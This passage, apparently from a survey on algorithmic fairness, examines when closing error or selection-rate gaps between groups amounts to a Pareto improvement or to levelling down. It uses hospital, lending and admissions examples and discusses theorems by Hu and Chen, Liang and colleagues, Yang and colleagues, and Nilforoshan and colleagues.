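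In medicine, two groups can have equally accurate diagnoses and fare very differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if one group's errors are mostly missed diagnoses and the other's are mostly false alarms, doctors may undertreat the first group and overtreat the second. Some errors also have little effect on patients. Doctors treat suspected rabies even after a negative test because missing a case would be so dangerous, so a more accurate test might not change anyone's treatment.

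Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe accuracy as a measure of welfare with unusual assumptions. Accuracy gives each person one unit of benefit for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and counts everyone equally. But the same error can harm some people more than others. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, note that rejection may hurt a qualified applicant more if that person has few other opportunities. Using German credit data, they looked for lending rules with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity. Many of these rules did poorly when judged by the lender's profit and the applicants' utility. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes a kind of auction to find out how much an accurate prediction is worth to each person.

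These examples are a reason to choose the measure carefully, but they don't refute the Pareto test, which works with any measure of benefit. Gap metrics need a measure too. A defender of the Pareto test can also manage with very little information about costs. If a group has $M$ misses and $F$ false alarms, its total harm is

$$c_{FN}M+c_{FP}F,$$

where $c_{FN}$ and $c_{FP}$ are the harms from one miss and one false alarm. When both $M$ and $F$ fall, the total falls whatever the two costs are.

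When one kind of error falls and the other rises, whether a group is better off depends on how bad each error is. Suppose option R caused 30 more false alarms in each group. Group A has one fewer miss under R, so it would gain only if a miss were more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. Group B has five fewer misses, so it would gain if a miss were more than 6 times as bad. If a miss were nine times as bad, R would help B and harm A, so it would no longer be a Pareto improvement.

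### Groups, people and decision-makers

Researchers use the word "Pareto" for three comparisons. Some compare group errors, as Martinez and colleagues do in their work on minimax fairness. Others compare the welfare of the people a system judges, and still others compare how well its results satisfy the people who run it.

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) measures a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a positive answer, assuming that a positive answer helps the person who gets it. Hu and Chen train a linear classifier with a limit on how unfair it may be, then tighten the limit. The classifier's boundary moves gradually, but a person's answer changes only when the boundary crosses that person's data. A slightly stricter limit can therefore make the classifier fit the data less well without changing anyone's answer. Tightening the limit further changes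 some people's answers, but not in any consistent direction. A "fairer" classifier can give both groups fewer positive answers, and Hu and Chen found Pareto-dominated classifiers on the Adult income data.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, compare policies by stakeholders' preferences. In their main example, a college has limited places, and its stakeholders value both academic preparedness and diversity but may weigh them differently. One admissions policy dominates another if all the stakeholders prefer it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies constrained by common causal definitions of fairness are almost always dominated in this sense.

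This comparison leaves out the applicants' interests. Suppose a college with 100 places admits 20 minority students and expects 70 of the class to graduate. A new policy would admit 25 minority students and produce 75 graduates. Everyone who values graduation and diversity will prefer the new policy, but at least five majority applicants will lose their places. The new policy dominates the old one for the stakeholders but isn't a Pareto improvement for the applicants.

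The frontier that Wilms and Heitz study, between a decision-maker's utility and a fairness score, also mainly describes the decision-maker's choices. They show that, for some fairness scores, the frontier includes rules that select people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher chance. The people passed over may not consider such a rule an improvement.

The argument from unanimity is that nobody has a reason to vote against a Pareto improvement. It supports the test only if the comparison covers everyone the policy affects. A college can reasonably ask whether a policy serves its own goals, but its administrators can't waive an applicant's complaint by agreeing among themselves.

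### Patients who lose when their group gains

Comparing the groups' average welfare can also hide losses within a group. Under option R, misses among group B's 100 sick patients fall from 20 to 15. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Sick patients in group B | R catches | R misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model catches | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Original model misses | 11 | 9 | 20 |
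| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

R catches 11 patients whom the original model missed, but misses 6 whom the original model caught. This is a net gain of five patients caught for the group, but the six newly missed patients are worse off, and some of them could die as a result.

A defender of R can reply that nobody knows in advance who the six will be. A sick patient who knows only that they belong to group B has a 20% risk of being missed under the original model and 15% under R, so they have a reason to choose R. This is a good reply as long as patients can't tell whether they are more likely to be among the six or the eleven.

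Sometimes they can. Suppose that 30 of the 100 sick patients are over 70, and that the original model missed 4 of them. If all 6 of the newly missed patients are over 70 and all 11 of the newly caught patients are younger, the miss rate rises from 13% to 33% for the older patients and falls from 23% to 7% for the younger ones. Patients know their own age, so the older ones have a reason to vote against R. The hospital could detect this by comparing age groups, but there are many other ways to divide the patients, and miss rates for small groups are unreliable.

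Requiring that no individual be made worse off would rule out most new models, because retraining usually changes some people's answers for the worse. The hospital could protect sick patients by flagging everyone whom either model flags. Group B would then have only 9 misses, but false alarms would increase unless both models flagged exactly the same healthy patients. In practice, researchers who claim a Pareto improvement for groups are making a claim about averages, which is weaker than the usual claim in welfare economics.

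### Choosing the baseline

A bad baseline can make the test too easy to pass. Suppose the hospital's engineers had trained the original model poorly, so that it missed 25 of every 100 sick patients in group A and 30 in group B. Option P, which misses 20 in each group, would be a Pareto improvement, even though R would be better than P for both groups. Researchers can make a fairness method look harmless by comparing it with a poorly tuned model.

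If the baseline is unjust, the test can protect unfair advantages. Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply to a firm, but biased managers give 40 interviews to men and 10 to women. Any move towards 25 each takes interviews away from men, so it can't be a Pareto improvement, even though the men's 15 extra interviews came from bias. Similar injustices may be harder to see in data, and Valdrighi and colleagues note that credit scores and repayment records may reflect structural inequality.

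A defender of the Pareto test can answer by changing the baseline, as Zafar and colleagues do when they compare each group's results with what it would get under parity. The firm could take as its baseline the interviews that unbiased managers would have offered, and the men would then have no claim to the extra 15 interviews. This seems reasonable, but the Pareto test doesn't determine which baseline is just. People who disagree about which advantages are unjust will also disagree about whom a change has harmed.

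If the baseline is already on the Pareto frontier, as R is, no other available option can pass. An intervention can then pass only by adding a new option, such as a model trained on more scans from group B.

Liu and colleagues measure the harm a lending policy does to a group against two baselines. A policy causes *active harm* if it lowers the group's average credit score from its present level, and *relative harm* if it leaves the average lower than a profit-maximising policy would. If the profit-maximising policy would raise the average by 5 points and a new policy would raise it by only 2, the new policy causes relative harm but not active harm.

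The result can also depend on when the evaluator makes the comparison. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) describes a simulation of lending over time. Without a fairness constraint, the advantaged group became much better off while the disadvantaged group stagnated. If stagnation means no loss, this was a Pareto improvement on the starting point. Demographic parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off, so it would have failed the Pareto test early in the simulation and passed it later.

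Valdrighi and colleagues found that a policy that starts on the Pareto frontier can also fall off it over time. Their frontier is the trade-off between the lender's losses and a fairness measure, such as the highest group rejection rate. Lending to people just below the break-even point costs the lender very little at first, and those who repay come back as better customers.

In one simulation with 500,000 applicants, an applicant's score rose by 75 points after repayment, fell by 150 after a default and fell by 50 after a rejection. By the second round, a policy that lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 or below was a better choice than policies that gave little or no weight to fairness. The lender didn't need to raise the cut-off for white applicants. All these simulations assume simple rules for how decisions change people's scores, so they are better evidence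 of what can happen than of what real lenders should expect.

### Trade-offs and fixed places

Option Q still has no ranking against the hospital's original model, however carefully the hospital chooses its measure and baseline. When there is a fixed number of places, every change in the groups' shares creates a conflict of this kind. Suppose a college has $K$ places, and groups A and B have $n_A$ and $n_B$ applicants with admission rates $s_A$ and $s_B$. Then

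$$n_As_A+n_Bs_B=K,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_A\,\Delta s_A=-n_B\,\Delta s_B.$$

If the total number of positive decisions is fixed, one group can receive more only if the other receives fewer. Hu and Chen's result that a stricter fairness constraint can reduce positive decisions in both groups therefore depends on letting the total fall.

A defender can reply that people often want a place for what it leads to, and the total of those benefits isn't fixed. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that offers some students help with an exam they need to graduate. Suppose the school has 100 places and gives 10 in each group to students who would pass without help. If the school could identify those students and give their places to 10 students in each group who would pass only with help, 10 more students in each group would pass, and nobody who would have passed under the old allocation would fail.

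Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a health authority that can screen only a fixed percentage of the population. A better model could find more cases in both groups with the same number of scans. But when the benefit is one of a fixed number of places, as with many jobs, even a better model can't give one group more places without giving the other fewer.

A decision-maker who chooses between such options weighs some people's welfare against other people's, even if unintentionally. Hu and Chen show how to infer, from a classifier's outputs, a set of weights that would make those outputs the best use of a fixed budget. Q adds as many misses in group A as it removes in the other group, so a hospital that cares only about avoiding misses can't choose Q over the original model if it believes a miss matters more in group A.

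### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed ways to judge changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Suppose a new lending model is worth \$900,000 to applicants in group B and costs applicants in group A \$500,000. If group B paid group A \$600,000, both groups would be better off than before, so the change passes. A change passes Hicks's test if the losers couldn't afford to pay the winners to give it up. Economists call the two together the Kaldor–Hicks test, which doesn't require anyone to actually pay.

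Critics object that compensation matters only if people receive it. If group B does pay, the change and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, so the compensation test is unnecessary. If it doesn't, group A is still \$500,000 worse off, even though group B could have compensated it. The test also tends to favour the rich, who can offer more money for the same benefit. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that Kaldor's version can approve a change and then approve reversing it. The test is especially hard to apply in a hospital, since a patient may not accept any sum in exchange for an undiagnosed cancer.

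The best defence of the Kaldor-Hicks test considers many decisions together. Hicks argued that if a society keeps adopting changes that pass the test, people who lose from one change will probably gain from others, and almost everyone will eventually be better off. This is more plausible when different people lose each time. Fairness researchers are often concerned with groups who lose repeatedly, for example when they apply for loans and then for jobs, and these groups have little reason to expect later gains to make up for their losses.

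### Efficient but unjust

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen objected that a society can be Pareto efficient and still be deeply unjust. A society where some people live in luxury while others starve is efficient if the only way to feed the hungry is to take something from the rich.

A medical model can be both Pareto efficient and unjust. Suppose a model misses no sick patients in group A but misses 70 of every 100 in group B. If every alternative misses at least one sick patient in group A, this model is on the Pareto frontier.

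Supporters of the Pareto principle can accept Sen's point, because believing that a Pareto improvement is better than what it replaces doesn't imply that every efficient situation is good. Rosenfeld and Xu separate the question of how to reach an efficient state from that of which efficient states are preferable, and the second question requires a judgement about equity.

Sen's objection is more damaging to people who would allow only changes that meet the no-harm condition. If the hospital used the model with 0 and 70 misses, they would have to reject an alternative with 1 miss per 100 sick patients in group A and 10 in group B. The alternative would prevent 60 missed diagnoses per 100 sick patients in group B, but it would harm group A slightly. Few people would accept that conclusion, so the no-harm condition is more plausible as one strong consideration among several than as an absolute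 rule.

### What an evaluator should declare

Before claiming that an intervention is a Pareto improvement, an evaluator should state:

1. **The measure.** Which outcomes count as benefits and harms? If one kind of error fell and another rose, how bad is each?
2. **The parties.** Does the claim concern groups, individuals or decision-makers? If it concerns groups, how many members did worse?
3. **The baseline.** Which model is the comparison, how well did engineers train it, and why is it a fair starting point?
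4. **The options.** What other models could the decision-maker use, and is the number of places fixed?
5. **The time and data.** When did the evaluator measure the effects, and did the measurements use new cases or the training data?

For option R, the hospital could report how far misses on new patients fall in each group compared with its current model, and state that false alarms don't rise in either group. It should also report how many patients in each group R newly catches and newly misses, and say that option S was available and would have been better for group A.

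## When closing a gap must make a group worse off

Option R narrows the hospital's gap and helps both groups, while option P closes the gap only by adding misses in group A. Several theorems describe when an option like R is available and when only options like P are left. The theorems differ in whether a model can use group membership and in how a group's outcome is measured, so their conclusions can seem to conflict.

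### How large a penalty leads to levelling down

Engineers often train a model to minimise its average error plus a penalty for the gap. For two groups of equal size, the score is

$$L=\frac{e_A+e_B}{2}+w\,|e_A-e_B|,$$

where $w$ is the weight on the gap and a lower score is better. This is the earlier score $W$ stated in errors, with $\lambda=2w$. While group A is better served, $e_A$ counts with a weight of $\tfrac12-w$ and $e_B$ with a weight of $\tfrac12+w$. Pure levelling down raises only $e_A$, so it improves the score exactly when $w>\tfrac12$.

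In the hospital, the original model scores $15+10w$ and P scores 20, so P scores better only if $w$ is above one half. At exactly one half, the score equals the higher of the two errors, and the rule becomes minimax fairness.

A hospital with a weight above one half might still avoid P if it has better options:

| Weight on the gap | Option with the best score |
|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | S |
| 1/8 to 3/4 | R |
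| 3/4 to 5/2 | Q |
| Above 5/2 | P |

R has fewer misses than Q in both groups, so a hospital with a weight above 3/4 picks a dominated option even when it doesn't choose P.

The threshold is lower when the better-served group is small. If group A makes up a share $p$ of the patients, the average error is $p\,e_A+(1-p)\,e_B$, and levelling down improves the score when $w>p$. If A has only 20% of the patients, a weight of 0.21 is enough, because an increase in A's error raises the average by only a fifth of that increase but narrows the gap by all of it.

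When $w$ is high, the score can improve even if a change hurts both groups. If $w$ is above one half and the groups are equal in size, the score improves when A's error rises by more than $(w+\tfrac12)/(w-\tfrac12)$ times as much as B's. With $w=1$, this ratio is 3, so if misses rise by eight in A, from 10 to 18, and by two in B, from 20 to 22, the score improves from 25 to 24.

Many methods cap the gap instead of explicitly penalising it, and minimise average error subject to the cap. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023) point out in *Algorithm Design* that this gives the same solutions as a penalty with a suitable weight. The weight is the amount by which average error rises when the cap narrows the gap by one more point, so an engineer who sets a cap also sets a weight, probably without knowing what it is. With groups of equal size, levelling down raises average error by half a point for each point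 it takes off the gap. If the model can treat the groups separately, the best way to meet a tightening cap is to use every method that raises average error by less than this first, and then to level down.

### Tightening a cap on a support vector machine

Hu and Chen worked out what happens to individual people as engineers tighten such a cap. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes and tries to keep a wide margin on both sides of it. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to person $i$'s true class, and let $z_i$ be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. Training solves

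$$\min_{\theta,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(\theta^\top x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0,$$

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)(\theta^\top x_i+b)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is how far person $i$ falls short of the margin, $C$ is the penalty for falling short, and $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_i$. The last line, the fairness cap, limits the covariance between group membership and the classifier's score, a quantity that is easier to optimise than the gap in selection rates.

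Besides the two groups, whose members benefit from positive answers, Hu and Chen count the decision-maker, whose aim is a low training loss, as a third party. They prove two results about any cap that affects the solution:

1. A small enough tightening changes nobody's answer and never lowers the decision-maker's loss, so the new outcome is at best equally good for all three parties.
2. If engineers keep tightening until somebody's answer changes, and that person loses a positive answer, the new outcome is strictly dominated. One group has lost a positive answer, the other group's answers are the same, and the decision-maker is no better off.

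It follows that someone who always prefers the outcome under the stricter cap must sometimes violate the Pareto principle.

The proof uses a number $\mu_i$ between 0 and $C$ that the training problem assigns to each person. It is 0 for people whom the classifier places correctly and beyond the margin, and $C$ for people whom it misclassifies. People exactly on the margin can have values in between. As $\varepsilon$ changes, the values for people on the margin change at constant rates and the other values stay fixed, so everyone's classification stays the same until someone joins or leaves the margin. Hu and Chen give formulas for finding the value of $\varepsilon$ at which this happens.

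Each of these steps takes something from only one group, but both groups lose if a series of steps affects people from each. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and gradually tightening the cap takes loans from six men and two women. The gap falls from 30 to 26 points, and both groups get fewer loans.

Hu and Chen found this pattern on the Adult income data, with women and men as the groups. The cap had no effect above about $\varepsilon=0.175$. As they tightened it below that value, the number of positive answers in each group went up and down, while the training loss only got worse.

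The paper detects changed predictions by treating everyone with $\mu_i=C$ as misclassified, but in a support vector machine such a person can also be on the correct side of the boundary, inside the margin. Its steps therefore only approximate the points where predictions change. The broader argument doesn't depend on this detail.

The choice of benefit matters more. In the second result, one of the two ways a person can lose a positive answer is that the classifier corrects a false positive. If the false positive was a loan the person would have failed to repay, losing it might be an improvement.

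### When raising both groups' errors can be justified

Hu and Chen show that a stricter cap can hurt both groups, but someone who cares a lot about equality might accept that. Liang and colleagues determine when anyone who cares about both errors and gaps could reasonably do so. They say that one pair of group errors *fairness-accuracy dominates* another, or FA-dominates it, if

$$e_A\le e'_A,\qquad e_B\le e'_B,\qquad |e_A-e_B|\le|e'_A-e'_B|,$$

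with at least one of the three strictly smaller. In the hospital, R FA-dominates the original model, because misses fall in both groups and the gap narrows. S doesn't, because the gap widens.

A fairness-accuracy preference is any complete ranking of error pairs that respects this relation. Such preferences include those of people who want the fewest errors overall, supporters of minimax fairness, and people who rank pairs by the gap and use errors only to break ties. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair FA-dominates, and every point on it is the best choice under some such preference. All of the hospital's five options except the original model are on this frontier, including P and Q, which other options Pareto dominate.

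The shape of the frontier depends on the model's inputs, such as scans and blood tests. For given inputs, a group's best model is the one with the lowest possible error for that group. Leaving aside some borderline cases, the inputs are *group-balanced* if each group has lower error than the other under its own best model, and *skewed* towards group A if A has lower error than group B under both groups' best models.

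With balanced inputs, the fairness-accuracy frontier is just the ordinary Pareto frontier. To see why, move along the Pareto frontier from A's best model to B's. A's error rises all the way and B's falls. B has the higher error at the start and A has it at the end, so somewhere in between both groups have the same error, $t$. (Models that make some decisions at random fill in any missing points.) Now take a proposal off the Pareto frontier, with errors $q_A$ and $q_B$:

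1. If both errors are at least $t$, the equal-error model has errors that are no higher and no gap at all, so it FA-dominates the proposal.
2. If one group, say A, has an error below $t$, then B's error must be above $t$, since otherwise the proposal would be better than a model on the Pareto frontier. Some model on the frontier has the same error for A and a lower error for B, though still above $t$. Its gap is smaller, so it FA-dominates the proposal.

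Suppose the Pareto frontier for two groups' errors runs in straight lines from 10% and 20% to 14% and 14%, and then to 20% and 10%. A proposed change from 10% and 20% to 12% and 21% would narrow the gap from 10 points to 9. But errors of 12% and 17% are also available, with a gap of only 5 points. However much a designer cares about equality, there is always a better way to narrow the gap than raising both groups' errors.

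With skewed inputs, this argument fails because the Pareto frontier may end before the errors are equal. Even B's best model leaves B with a higher error than A. No other model can lower B's error, so one that narrows the gap must raise A's error by more than it raises B's. Someone who gives the gap enough weight will choose such a model. Liang and colleagues note that such people exist, citing an experiment by Fisman and colleagues in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division that was worse for everybody.

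Liang and colleagues give an example of skewed inputs in which a model sees only a score of 0 or 1. Half of each group has $Y=1$, and the score is right about 75% of group A and two-thirds of group B. The best model for either group follows the score. To narrow the gap, an attribute-blind model has to go against the score for some people, which adds errors in A one and a half times as fast as in B. The gap closes only when the errors reach 50% in both groups, so the model is no better than a coin toss:

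| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the score | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
| Attribute-blind, no gap | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Attribute-aware, no gap | 33% | 33% | 0 |

In terms of the penalty, the coin toss is the best attribute-blind choice only if $w$ is above 2.5.

Inputs may be balanced when they mean different things in different groups. Liang and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of address could be a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for new jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. They expect inputs to be skewed when the data are more informative about one group, for example because clinics keep better records for rich patients. A hospital can check whether its inputs are balanced or skewed by training the best model it can for each group on the same inputs and comparing the errors.

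#### Models that use group membership

An attribute-aware model can follow a separate rule for each group, so it can reach the lowest possible error for both groups at once. Unless these two errors are equal, the inputs count as skewed. Once both groups have their best rule, each further step along the frontier narrows the gap by pure levelling down, raising the better-served group's error and leaving the other group's error unchanged, as in the last row of the table.

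The hospital hasn't reached that point yet. If it can use different models for different patients, it could use S for group A and R for group B, missing 4 of every 100 sick patients in group A and 15 in group B. Each group would do at least as well as under any of the original options, and the hospital would no longer have to choose between R and S. The gap would be 11 points, wider than the current 10. If group B's miss rate couldn't be lowered further, the hospital could narrow the gap only by missing more sick patients in group A.

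#### Banning an informative input

Regulators sometimes control what information a model gets, while a company chooses the model. Liang and colleagues imagine a test that is always right about group A and right 60% of the time about group B. Half of each group is qualified, so without the test the company can only guess, and the error rate is 50% for both groups. With the test, the error rate is 0% for group A and 40% for group B. A regulator who cares most about the gap in error rates would ban the test, although the ban makes both groups worse off.

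If the regulator can use group membership, it can add random noise to group A's results until the test is right 60% of the time for that group too. Both groups then have a 40% error rate, which is better for both than a ban. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when regulators can tailor information to each group, a regulator with a fairness-accuracy preference always has a better choice than banning an input completely, provided that the input would change the best decision for some people in the worse-served group. If regulators can't use group membership, a ban may be the best choice for some of them. One of the paper's examples is the decision of some universities to ignore admission test scores.

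### Selection rates with and without group membership

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, measure a group's outcome by how often its members get a positive answer. They use whichever rate the chosen metric compares and call it the notion-target rate:

$$\mathrm{Rate}_g=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=g,\;Y\in y^*).$$

For demographic parity, $y^*$ includes everyone. For equal opportunity, it includes only people with $Y=1$. For predictive equality, which compares false positive rates, it includes only people with $Y=0$. A higher rate counts as better, and the advantaged group is the one with the higher rate before the intervention.

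They study the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest expected cost that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of the population. Their results therefore don't depend on small samples or on a clumsy training method. Let $\eta(v)$ be the probability that a person with information $v$ has $Y=1$, and let $c$ be the cut-off that the costs of errors imply. Without a cap on the gap, the best rule selects people with $\eta(v)>c$. With a cap, it selects people with

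$$\eta(v)>c+\lambda\,\nu(v),$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how tight the cap is and $\nu(v)$ depends on the metric and on how closely $v$ is associated with each group.

For an attribute-aware model under demographic parity, with A as the advantaged group, $\nu$ is $1/\Pr(G=A)$ for members of A and $-1/\Pr(G=B)$ for members of B. This raises the cut-off for A, which can only lose positive answers, and lowers it for B, which can only gain them. With groups of equal size, $c=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the cut-off becomes 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Yang and colleagues prove the same result for equal opportunity and predictive equality, and show that the effect on each group never shrinks as the cap tightens.

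By contrast, precision falls. The additional people selected in group B are less likely to be qualified than those selected before, so a smaller share of B's positive answers are correct. Yang and colleagues warn that in lending, the additional defaults can make the whole group look riskier.

#### Masked candidates

An attribute-blind model can't set a cut-off for each group, so it has to rely on other features. For demographic parity,

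$$\nu(x)=\frac{\Pr(G=A\mid x)}{\Pr(G=A)}-\frac{\Pr(G=B\mid x)}{\Pr(G=B)}.$$

The cut-off rises for people whose features are more typical of group A and falls for people whose features are more typical of group B. Some members of each group have features typical of the other, and Yang and colleagues call them *masked* candidates. Their cut-off moves in the direction meant for the other group, so both groups can gain or lose together.

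Suppose that 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply for loans, and a lender approves everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 400 applicants from A and 250 from B, a gap of 15 percentage points. Applicants close to the cut-off have one of two profiles. The lender approves those with Profile 1 (150 people in A and 50 in B) and rejects those with Profile 2 (50 in A and 150 in B). A regulator then caps the gap at 5 points.

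An attribute-blind lender can meet the cap by rejecting everyone with profile 1 or by approving everyone with profile 2. If the chances of repaying are 52% for profile 1 and 40% for profile 2, rejecting profile 1 is cheaper. If they are 60% and 49%, approving profile 2 is cheaper. An attribute-aware lender would reject only members of A or approve only members of B:

| Cheapest way to meet the cap | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Gap |
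|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 400 | 250 | 15 points |
| Reject profile 1, attribute-blind | 250 | 200 | 5 points |
| Reject profile 1, attribute-aware | 300 | 250 | 5 points |
| Approve profile 2, attribute-blind | 450 | 400 | 5 points |
| Approve profile 2, attribute-aware | 400 | 350 | 5 points |

The 50 members of group B with profile 1 are masked candidates. They lose their loans under an attribute-blind rule that is supposed to help their group. Members of group A with profile 2 gain loans under the same rule.

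To find out in general which way the rates will move, Yang and colleagues use the ratio

$$\zeta(x)=\frac{\eta(x)-c}{\nu(x)}.$$

For people whose answers the lender might change, $\zeta$ is the cost of changing the answer relative to how much the change narrows the gap. In the first version of the example, $\zeta$ is 0.02 for rejecting profile 1 and 0.10 for approving profile 2. If $\zeta$ is never higher for people with A-like features than for people with B-like features, neither group's rate can rise. If $\zeta$ is always lower for people with B-like features, neither group's rate can fall.

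These conditions are very strong. Anyone with B-like features whom the model already accepts has a negative $\zeta$, so the condition for both rates to fall can hold only if the original model rejected everybody with B-like features. The condition for both rates to rise can hold only if it accepted everybody with A-like features. The conditions aren't necessary, though, since the lending example meets neither and both groups' rates still move in the same direction. The theorem establishes that even the best possible attribute-blind model can level down, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

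### Causal definitions of fairness

Nilforoshan and colleagues reach a broader conclusion about definitions of fairness that refer to cause and effect. One of these, counterfactual equalized odds, requires a college's admission rate to be the same for every race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who wouldn't. Another, path-specific fairness, requires an applicant's chance of admission to be the same as if their race had been different and the difference had acted only through certain causal paths. A college might choose the path from race through educational opportunities to test scores.

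The college's stakeholders value admitting an applicant with features $x$ at

$$u(x)=\Pr(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{applicant belongs to the target group}],$$

where each stakeholder has a different $\lambda\ge0$ for diversity. The theorem states that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies either definition is dominated by another that needs no more places and that every stakeholder prefers.

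The proof for counterfactual equalized odds works by counting equations. Any policy on the stakeholders' Pareto frontier must admit the applicants with the best prospects in each group, down to some cut-off, so with two groups there are two cut-offs to choose. These must satisfy three equations: one for filling the places, one for equal admission rates across the groups among applicants who would graduate, and one for equal rates among the rest. Two unknowns can satisfy three equations only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues make this precise by fixing the only pair of cut-offs that could work and then shifting a few applicants across a cut-off, which breaks one of the equalities.

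"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. If there are $m$ possible combinations of features and outcomes, a distribution is a list of $m$ probabilities that add up to 1. Together, all such lists form a geometric shape, which is a triangle when $m = 3$. The exceptions to the theorem take up no volume in this shape, just as a line drawn across a triangle has no area. A distribution picked at random therefore has zero probability of being an exception. The proof extends this idea to infinitely many combinations, for which ordinary volume isn't defined.

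The theorem shows that exceptions are very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the losses are large. A constrained policy could be dominated by one that produces only a tiny fraction of a graduate more. The result also covers only stakeholders with preferences of this kind, so someone who values equal treatment for its own sake might still prefer the constrained policy.

In some cases the loss is clearly large. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college knew only race and test scores, and applicants in the target group had had fewer educational opportunities. Under path-specific fairness, the college had to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their scores. A short argument explains why:

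1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Path-specific fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been if their race had been different.
2. None of those chances can be higher than the highest, so the average can equal the highest only if they are all the same.
3. If any test score is possible after the change of race, everyone in the other group must have this same chance. Applying the requirement to all remaining applicants gives them the same chance too.

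If the college also knew each applicant's age, and race had no effect on age, the college could admit people by age but still not by test score. The argument fails if changing race would shift every score by the same fixed amount, because the college could then use a different cut-off for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think effects this regular are rare.

For every causal definition of fairness tested, the simulated college could have had both more graduates and more students from the target group under another policy. The theorem doesn't cover one of these definitions, counterfactual predictive parity, which requires only that rejected applicants of each race would have graduated at the same rate if admitted. A policy on the frontier can sometimes satisfy it.

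### Where the results agree and seem to conflict

| Result | Model may use group membership | Measure of outcome | What narrowing the gap can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | Error | Harms the better-served group only |
| Liang and colleagues, balanced inputs | No | Error | Need never harm both groups |
| Liang and colleagues, skewed inputs | No | Error | May have to harm both groups |
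| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Selection rate | Helps one group, harms the other |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Selection rate | Helps or harms either group, or both |
| Hu and Chen | No | Positive answers | Can harm both groups |
| Nilforoshan and colleagues | Yes | Stakeholders' preferences | Almost always a dominated policy |

These results don't imply that narrowing a gap always hurts someone, because they compare models that are already the best of their kind for the available information. The hospital's original model isn't, so R can narrow the gap and help both groups. When no such option is left, the results all suggest getting better information about group B, which can lower its errors directly. If that information turns skewed inputs into balanced ones, there is no reason to harm both groups for the sake of equality.

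For attribute-aware models, Yang and colleagues find that the disadvantaged group gains, while Liang and colleagues find that only the better-served group's outcome changes. The findings differ because they use different measures. When a lender lowers its cut-off for group B, more people in B get loans, so B gains as measured by selection rate. But the original cut-off already minimized the cost of errors for B, so the new one can only make predictions for B worse.

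P gives group B no benefit, but this is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which covers only metrics that compare a single rate. P comes from equalized odds, which requires two rates to be equal across groups. If the hospital wanted only equal true positive rates and could accept more false alarms, the best way to close the gap would be to lower the cut-off for B and raise it for A. Fewer sick patients in B would be missed, but B would have more false alarms.

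Hu and Chen's classifier doesn't use group membership to make decisions, so their finding that both groups can lose fits the attribute-blind case of Yang and colleagues. This finding also doesn't contradict what Liang and colleagues prove about balanced inputs, because they measure accuracy and fairness with the same errors, while Hu and Chen minimise one quantity, cap a second and judge the groups by a third.

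With balanced inputs, some model on the Pareto frontier has equal errors, so the theorem about causal definitions does not extend to every kind of equality. Equal errors require only one equality, while counterfactual equalized odds requires two, and the college must also fill a fixed number of places. Nilforoshan and colleagues extend their result to ordinary equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires only one equality, so counting equations gives no reason to expect the same result there. The dominating policy in their theorem also need not be better for applicants of every race, whereas minimax models are at least as good as equal-error models for every group.

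Yang and colleagues' reassuring result about attribute-aware models depends on measuring how well off people are by the same rate that the constraint equalises. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, consider a regulator who makes a profit-seeking bank equalise the groups' average benefit but has to guess how much people benefit from a loan. They prove that the constraint helps the disadvantaged group if the regulator's guess correctly identifies that group.

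If a gap metric and a measure of benefit disagree about which group is worse off, closing the gap can hurt the group that benefits less. Suppose a bank lends to 50% of group A and 40% of group B, but a loan is worth twice as much to people in B because they have fewer other ways to borrow. If a loan to someone in A is worth 1 unit, the average benefit is 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B. B still counts as disadvantaged under demographic parity because its lending rate is lower. If the bank responds by lending to 45% of each group, the average benefit falls to 0.45 in A, which was already worse off, and rises to 0.9 in B.

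## What bias mitigation did to each group in experiments

The theorems about closing a gap mostly describe the best possible models given the available information. Engineers train real models on limited data with imperfect methods, so they need experiments to find out what their interventions do to each group. Most papers that propose a fairness method report only overall accuracy and a gap metric. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that these two figures can't show whether a model works better for the disadvantaged group.

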